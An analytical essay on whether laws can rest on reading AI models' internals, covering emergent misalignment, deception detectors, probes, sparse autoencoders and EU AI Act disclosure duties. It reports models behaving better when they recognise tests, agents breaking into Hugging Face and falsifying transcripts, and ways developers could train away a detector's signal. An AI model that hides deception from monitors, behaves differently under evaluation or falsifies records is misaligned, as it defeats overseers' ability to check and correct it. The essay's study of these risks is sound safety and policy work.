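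The control experiments make it unlikely that the result is a side effect of fine-tuning in general. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. If so, an inspector who read only the code in the training file would have missed the difference.

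None of this takes much training. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 6,000 examples come to 6 million tokens, far too few to approach the EU's one-third threshold for a modified model. It doesn't require many new weights either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have produced the effect with a single "rank-1 adapter", a small add-on trained while the original weights stay fixed. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

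Rules about the training data would face a similar problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misbehave by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They threw out every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining, apparently meaningless numbers could still pick up the bad behaviour.

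The effect may be less robust than the first reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in an open-weight model and at first found that about 40 good examples reversed it. That quick recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones. This weakens some explanations of the effect, but it shouldn't reassure regulators, because even the length of the training answers can alter the outcome. A rule that excused developers from retesting after a "small" change to the weights would therefore be unsafe.

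### Requiring an architecture

A network's architecture is the set of components it has and how they connect. A law can define an architecture, and inspectors can check for it in the code. But models with the same architecture can differ in how harmful they are. GPT-4o had the same architecture before and after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code, so a rule about architecture would have applied equally to both versions.

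A law might do better to require an architecture that makes the model easier to understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a candidate. Its design puts a "concept module" between the main network and the final step that chooses words, so that every prediction passes through a set of explicit concepts. An inspector could see which concepts were active and change them to see how the output changed. But the module comes after a large transformer, and knowing which concepts the transformer activates does not fully explain why it activates them. Inspectors would also have to test the labels, because a developer might train a module in which a concept with a harmless label carries other information as well.

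Lawmakers would also have to choose among competing designs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups the existing attempts under five design principles. Some tie parts of the model to human concepts, some divide it into separate modules, and others keep most of its internal units inactive at any one time. A model could do well on one of these principles and badly on another. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), finds that language models with built-in transparency typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

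A mandate could also block improvements. Most language models produce text from left to right, one token at a time. The developers of the concept module instead chose a diffusion model, which can fill in words in any order, partly because that made it easier to trace an output back to the input. A law passed a few years ago requiring left-to-right generation would have banned this design. Coglianese and Lazer's objection to prescribing the means in a changing industry applies here.

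### Banning a "deception" signal

If researchers find a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the model deceives someone, a law could ban the release of any model in which the pattern exceeds a set level. This candidate is the most like the drink-driving limit and has the clearest potential link to harm.

Researchers usually look for such a pattern by comparing two sets of answers, for example deceptive and honest ones. They record the activations for each set, average them, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The result is a list of numbers called a direction. To score a new answer, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the list and add the products. A high score means the activations resemble those of the deceptive set.

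A law that used this method would have to specify which examples count as deception. A model writing dialogue for a con man in a novel produces lies without deceiving the reader. Two inspectors who chose different examples could get different directions and reach different verdicts on the same model.

Regulators would also need to know whether a detector built on one model works on another. The evidence is mixed in recent research on fine-tuned models that misbehave broadly, like Betley and colleagues'. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar directions in independently fine-tuned models and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on those directions. Its own experiments traced which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, contributed most to the direction. Three of the top five locations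 were the same in every fine-tuned model. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general direction that transferred from one such model to another. How closely a question resembled the training data was a better predictor of bad answers. These results may be compatible, since similar directions can still differ too much for one detector to work on both models. A legal limit would require either a detector that transfers or an agreed way to build a new one for each model.

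Inspectors would have to calibrate the detector against actual behaviour, but researchers have not settled how to measure it. Usually, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100, and researchers count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers rescored identical answers with a different judge or cut-off. Their own benchmark scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, on 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Separate scores would help a regulator define deception, but they describe a model's answers, not its internals.

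*An Emergent Mirage* adds another reason for doubt. Rao and colleagues tracked internal changes that earlier research had linked to the onset of bad behaviour, and found that the changes and the behaviour did not consistently occur together during training.

The ban would give developers a reason to train their models until the signal disappeared. That training might remove the deception, or only the part the detector could pick up. Domingues and colleagues cite attempts to cure misalignment that produced models which passed standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context triggered them. Updating a model can also make the old list of numbers useless, because each number in a direction belongs to a particular place in the network, and reordering the units is enough to break the match. Current tools can pick up some warning signs inside a model, and a developer may be wise to use them,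 but a sign can be useful without being reliable enough to serve as a legal limit.

### What a short explanation has to leave out

The last candidate rule would let companies use only models that somebody can explain, without specifying any particular feature of the internals. Burrell's problem of expertise applies here too, because an explanation that satisfies another developer may mean nothing to a defendant. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that courts also want to know what should have happened. When a doctor misses a diagnosis, a court asks what information the doctor considered and whether a competent doctor would have reasoned that way, and a list of a model's calculations does not answer that kind of question.

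There is also a mathematical limit. Shrisha Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about it for at least one input. The proof treats the model as a function f that turns each input into an output. An explanation is another function, g, that takes the same inputs and predicts what f will do. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. The theorem is then:

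if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x)

Here c is a constant that depends on the programming language. To prove the result by contradiction, suppose the explanation were right for every input. Its program would then do everything the model does, so it would be a program for the model that is shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

The theorem is sound, but it depends on strict assumptions. It assumes that an explanation must predict every output of the model exactly, and that program length is a fair measure of simplicity, although a long list of plain rules can be easier to follow than a short program. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a regulator could not work out how long the explanation of a given model must be. A model with billions of weights might even have a much shorter equivalent that nobody has found.

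The theorem also guarantees only one error, which could be on a string of gibberish that nobody will ever type. Rao goes on to argue that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. That follows if "error" means the worst mistake on any possible input, since one wrong yes-or-no answer is then enough, but not if the regulator cares about the average error on inputs that people actually use. The proof gives no figure for that average, which could be tiny.

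A law requiring a complete, short and perfectly accurate explanation would therefore be impossible to satisfy. But regulators often need a reliable answer to one narrow question, such as whether a lender's model gave an applicant a lower score because of their postcode. An inspector can change only the postcode and run the model again. For 10,000 past applicants that takes 20,000 runs, and the result is exact for those applicants and that change, even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. This fits Rao's own recommendation to specify, for each purpose, which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what form the explanation may take.

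### Rudin's case for interpretable models

People can read some models directly, without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use these models wherever they can. Seven years before the complexity theorem, she put the point behind it in ordinary language: "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. When an explanation matches 90% of the time, a defendant can't know whether their case is in the other 10%.

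Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant can check the prediction by hand and find a mistake. With COMPAS's 130 factors, a typing error rate of 1% per factor would leave at least one error in about 73% of the forms.

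COMPAS also shows how an explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could use race to predict the scores accurately even if COMPAS had calculated them without it.

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common belief, readable models need not be less accurate on structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

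Rudin drafts two possible mandates. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For a single task, both mandates do fairly well on the five tests. Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition of "interpretable", but a regulator could write one for bail decisions and another for credit. Two inspectors could run both models on the same past cases and repeat the comparison after each update. A company might search half-heartedly for a simple alternative, but under the stronger mandate a rival or a university could prove it wrong by producing one.

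### Complex models with targeted checks

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), a study of lending, challenges the idea that simpler models are better. It uses about 300,000 American credit files, each with 518 variables, to simulate a lender and a regulator. The lender wants to predict who will repay a credit card. The regulator also wants to reduce the gap in scores between minority applicants and everyone else. The regulator can either restrict the lender to a simple model with five variables, or allow a complex one and check it with a simple summary.

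In the second case, the regulator picks five variables, measures how the complex model's scores vary with them, and requires those relationships to match target values. A general check uses the five variables that best predict repayment. A targeted check uses the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, because those are the most likely to produce an unfair gap. In the results below, the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the actual outcome.

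| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general check | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted check | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted check beat both simple models on fairness and accuracy. The summary left out most of what the model did, but it covered the part the regulator cared about. Blattner and colleagues also show that a simple model would be the better choice when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in a few variables than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want.

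The study does not refute Rudin, because its simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and Rudin recommends putting real effort into building the best readable model for the task. Somebody would have to build one on the same credit data to settle the matter. The targeted check also depends on the regulator knowing what it is worried about. Blattner and colleagues' lender wanted accurate predictions and had no wish to discriminate, but a lender that wanted to discriminate could try to hide the bias in the other 513 variables. Still, the results are a good reason to prefer Rudin's comparison of actual performance to a ban on complex models in all high-stakes decisions.

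### Why open-ended generation has no simple substitute

Rudin's comparison and the targeted check both need a defined task, which a credit model has and a general-purpose chatbot does not. The range of possible output also makes a simple substitute hard to imagine. If a chatbot chooses from 50,000 tokens at each step, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of only 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still include letters, recipes, legal arguments and computer programs. Three rules can be enough to sort defendants into two groups, but not to write text like this. The concept-module design is the closest to a readable substitute, but unless it matched ordinary models on all of these tasks, a law requiring it would take abilities away from users. Inspectors could not tell when it had matched them, because there is no agreed way to score performance across all of these tasks.

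Simple tools can do some of the jobs that people give to generative models. A shop can answer questions about opening hours from a fixed list, and a court can score defendants with three rules instead of a chatbot. Rudin's stronger mandate would work here if lawmakers applied it to specific uses. Anyone who wanted to make a listed kind of decision with a generative model would first have to show that no readable model did it as well. The mandate would also tighten by itself as research improved, because each new readable model that matched a black box on one of those decisions would rule out using the black box there.

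## What can be read inside a model today

Nobody can yet write a general rule on large models' internals that passes the five drafting tests. But researchers can read some useful information from those internals, and some developers already act on what they find. A regulator could ask to see these findings long before it could set a legal limit on what they show. How much it should trust the findings depends on how the tools work and how often they are wrong.

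### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one thing from a model's activations, such as whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. To build one, a researcher labels a few thousand prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's calculations. A standard fitting procedure finds a multiplier for each activation so that the products add up to a high score for harmful prompts and a low score for harmless ones. The "deception" direction is a crude probe of this kind.

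In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for harmful requests on Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set, and decoys, such as a harmful-looking text that the user only wanted repeated in capital letters. The probes classified these unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly. Running the probes takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

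Companies have started to build live monitors using probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing it properly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

A probe has two limits that matter in law. It detects only what it was trained to detect, and it can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. A probe might recover an applicant's ethnicity from the activations of a lender's model even if ethnicity had no effect on the decision. To find out whether it had an effect, someone would have to change the input or the activations and see whether the decision changed.

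### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes only help someone who already knows what to look for. Anyone else needs a list of the concepts inside the model. That list is hard to build from individual neurons, the units in the network that each produce a single activation, because some neurons respond to unrelated things. The most famous one that early researchers found, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

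The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A concept's score is found by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in its row and adding the results. A text about cats gives activations of 1 and 0, so cats score 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. For a text about cats and cars, the two rows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. Cats and cars then each score about 0.5 and law scores about −1, so the scores are lower but still identify the right concepts. If all three concepts appear, the rows cancel out and none can be detected. The packing works when few concepts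 are active at once, which is true of most short texts. But anyone who looks at neuron 1 alone will see it respond to cats, cars and law, and may conclude that it has no particular meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this packing. It turns the model's activations into a much longer list of candidate concepts, then uses that list to approximate the original activations. Its training penalises both errors in the approximation and the number of concepts switched on, so it learns to represent each piece of text with only a few. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that switch it on most strongly.

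A detector that Smith and colleagues built from these cleaner concepts did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, though they had hoped it would do better. A detector that used a single concept could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

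The autoencoder did help find a fault in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with different formatting, such as how often prompts ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to spot the formatting instead of the harm. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well. After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. If a law required developers to file an autoencoder's list of concepts, the list would be long and might still omit the concept the regulator cared about.

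### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By December 2025 the same team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason. Another is that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which a large model reasons at length and takes many actions. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the first part did. The team does not rule out eventually reaching a full explanation. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Neel Nanda, a team member and a founder of the field, is more pessimistic and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

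The team now picks a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

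Nobody had to explain the whole model to do this. A regulator who had seen only the original test report would have read an accurate but badly misleading figure. The 8% is not a true rate either, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to verify that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test rather than from the intervention itself.

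### Translating activations into text

A newer tool produces a description in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair:

1. The first copy receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a short description of them.
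2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a close match, and corrects the second copy's errors.

If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the description alone, the description must carry much of the information in them. The researchers measure the match as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average)

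A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The translators reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The tool has already helped find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker because of slight, misleading cues. This led the team to look in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

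Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the description suggested that it would end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new rhyme then usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

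The translations can also be false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes. The training rewards only a close match, whether or not the description is true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind approach, warns that the tool can invent the thinking that someone is trying to monitor. Anyone can catch an invented king by reading the passage, but nobody has an independent record of a model's unspoken suspicions to compare with the translation.

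Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in much the same way as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

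Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator could therefore ask at least one large developer for this kind of internal evidence, but a law shouldn't rely on it alone, since the developer wouldn't either.

### The case that neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the field gave up on full explanation too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find some of that evidence in 2019, when a circuit in an image model seemed to hide a car concept among unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, no later part of the network reads the car concept back out of those neurons, so they were not hiding it.

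The researchers could originally interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have extended one idea step by step. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

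Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, which would leave between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

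In a companion study of a related model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then gave the description to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and it is much easier to tell a passage about ships from a random one than from another passage about ships that leaves the neuron inactive. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

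Goodfire has a commercial stake in this. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying the company or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in a programme run by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reached partly similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts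 at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examines whether neurons are useful for safety. Without further training, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped check "unlearning", in which a developer trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could therefore tell a regulator in good faith that it had deleted knowledge of cyberattacks when it had not, and evidence from inside the model might reveal the mistake.

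Even if nearly every neuron turns out to have a clear label, the network would still not be readable like a program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect two components that never work together in practice. These connections are useless or slightly harmful, but they look like part of the mechanism. An inspector could therefore know what every neuron responds to and still not know which connections produced an answer. The dispute over superposition matters a great deal to researchers, but settling it would not by itself give lawmakers something to regulate.

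### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers many small regions, and some will match any pattern by chance. If each region has a 5% chance of a false match, testing 10,000 regions produces about 500 false matches.

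*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT, an older language model, that has random weights instead of trained ones and so has learned nothing. Researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe still did better than chance. A random network scrambles the words but doesn't erase them, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations that a probe can learn to tell apart. Someone who saw only the probe's score might conclude that the network had learned to recognise opinions.

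The paper collects similar failures of other tools. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently meaningful concepts in random networks, and others have got plausible explanations from such networks using methods that intervene on the internals. Researchers can catch many of these errors by running the same analysis on the trained model and on 20 copies with randomised weights. If the tool had found nothing real, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of scoring highest. This control is simple and takes few resources, so a regulator could reasonably expect a developer to run it.

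A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose two pathways in a model can each produce the same answer. One expert shows that the first pathway is enough, another shows the same for the second, and switching off either one alone doesn't change the answer. In a lawsuit, each side could call an expert with sound experiments and a different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

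This criticism applies to some of the findings above more than others. A test on unfamiliar data, like DeepMind's, is good evidence that a probe detects harmful requests, whatever the network does with the information. The mouse experiment is better evidence than a plausible description because it changed what the model wrote. Labels that nobody has tested in either way deserve the least trust.

### What a regulator could require now

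The evidence supports a duty to report. For each serious risk that a law names, and after each serious incident, a developer could have to state:

- whether anyone examined the model's internals, and which behaviours they looked for
- which tool they used, on which version of the model
- what they found, including nothing
- how often the tool was right on cases with known answers, and how it did on randomised copies of the model

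The developer already has this information or can get it with known methods. The duty doesn't depend on a particular tool, so it would still have applied after the decline of sparse autoencoders. A developer that had not looked would have to say so.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither the 91-page report on the break-in by METR, an independent evaluator, nor OpenAI's own 51-page report. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

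Someone at OpenAI may have examined the internals without mentioning it, but readers of the reports can't tell. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident, because recording new activations requires running the model.

A regulator should treat a positive finding as a reason to investigate, because even a good detector raises many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, 100 of which involve deception. If it catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 10,100 alarms, and only about one in 100 is correct. An investigator can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the tool, as Anthropic's team did when it traced the Russian answers to faulty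 training data. A regulator could act on that data even if it didn't trust the translation that led to it. If a positive finding were itself an offence, developers would have a good reason to stop looking for problems.

### Why a clean reading proves little

When a developer reports that it searched a model for deception and found none, how much that should reassure a regulator depends on how often the tool detects deception that is present. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model deceives its testers, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If the tool catches 80% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the regulator's estimate from 10% to 2.3%. If it catches 10% of them, the estimate falls only to 9.5%.

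Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for a large model that has learned to deceive on its own. Researchers mostly measure detection rates on models they have trained to misbehave, and deception that arises without such training may look different inside the model. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. A search may also miss deception because it covers the wrong layer or because a translation of the activations leaves out the relevant information.

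A law should therefore hold developers to their other duties, such as testing the model's behaviour and reporting incidents, even when an inspection of the model's internals finds no problems. Otherwise developers would have an incentive to choose the tool least likely to find any.

### What a binding limit would need

A legal limit would need much better evidence, because a company could lose the right to sell its product over a single reading. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of many monitoring techniques that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". Lawmakers would have to choose the exact standards, but it is possible to work out roughly what they would involve.

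The first requirement is accuracy on cases where somebody knows the right answer. Anthropic has run an exercise of this kind. One team trained a model with a hidden defect, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the defect was. One model is far too few for a legal standard. To show with 95% confidence that a tool catches at least 95% of a given kind of defect, testers would need 59 independently trained models with that defect, and the tool would have to catch every one. Measuring false alarms takes even more testing. For roughly nine in ten alarms to be correct in the example of a million conversations, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 100,000. Showing that a monitor is that accurate would take about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

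Replication is a separate requirement, since a tool that is accurate when its builders use it can be unreliable elsewhere. Two laboratories would have to follow the same written instructions, collect their own examples, build the detector separately and reach the same verdict on nearly every model. They would also have to repeat the work after each significant update to a model, because the old detector may not work on the new version.

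The tool would also have to withstand developers who want to pass. A regulator could pay a skilled team, with as much computing power as a developer would use, to train models that misbehave without triggering the detector. If the team succeeded cheaply, companies would mostly respond to the limit by hiding the signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research that manipulated maps of which parts of an image mattered to a model without changing the model's predictions, which is already some reason to worry. A regulator could keep some detectors secret, but developers might still learn about them from repeated results.

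None of the tools described here has met these standards. A detector for harmful requests is the most likely to meet them first, because people who read a request mostly agree on whether it is harmful. Detecting deception by the model is much harder, since nobody can label the examples with confidence unless they caused the deception themselves.

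## Telling users and affected people

People who deal with an AI system may want to know whether they are talking to a machine, whether a video is real, or why a lender turned them down. Most have no use for readings of the system's internals. A company can tell them that they are talking to a machine, or that a video is fake, without understanding how its model works. Explaining why a model turned somebody down is much harder, because nobody can fully explain how the model reached its decision.

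### Notice of dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot, voice assistant or AI agent to design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies to the system rather than the model inside it, so a shop that commissions a chatbot built on another company's model and launches it under its own name is responsible for the notice.

People must get the notice no later than their first interaction. The Act does not prescribe the wording, but under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is not enough to put a line in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", state generally that a website's services use AI, or tell people that "this system uses LLMs". The guidelines also say that a telephone system has to give the notice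 in words, because callers may not know what a tone means.

One prominent message disclosing that the system is an AI is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easier to mislead or may become attached, as with children, companion chatbots and health or financial advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. An AI agent must disclose whom it is acting for too, so if it phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers should learn that the caller is an AI and whom it represents.

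The provider doesn't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional programmers qualifies, but a public help-desk chatbot doesn't, because people can know that chatbots exist without recognising one. Systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, such as an undercover AI agent, are also exempt, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as an AI.

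The duty to notify covers only direct interaction with AI. If an employee has an AI draft a reply, checks it properly and sends it, the rule doesn't require telling the customer. It also doesn't require telling job applicants that a program is ranking them in the background. However, Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when a system is meant to read their emotions or sort them into categories by their biometric data. A separate duty, part of the delayed high-risk rules, covers people subject to high-risk decisions, such as hiring.

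People who get the notice can check the answers more carefully, withhold private details or look for a human to talk to. Article 50 does not give them a right to talk to a human, and they do not learn from the notice how often the system is wrong.

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can change what they do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 6,255 customers of a financial company to sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as well as proficient workers. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew it was a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was the same chatbot. A seller might therefore want to hide the notice, so a rule on its timing and wording is worth having. The experiment doesn't show whether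 customers who were told made better decisions, since some may have been wise to refuse the offer. Chatbots have also changed a great deal since 2019, and the effect today could be much smaller.

### Labels that people can see

Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deepfake is an image, audio or video made or altered by AI that resembles something real and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "real" to include a person who does not exist but plausibly could. An advertisement needs a label if AI has made the product look better than it is, but a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

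The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its label is an icon with the letters "AI", which people must be able to see without clicking. On a video, the icon appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. An audio-only deepfake opens with a short spoken disclaimer. Films, satire and similar works can use a less intrusive disclosure.

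The exceptions to the labelling rules exclude much of the content people encounter. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can print AI-written articles without telling its readers. A quick grammar check does not count as a review. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers, and neither are individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, though the video may break other laws.

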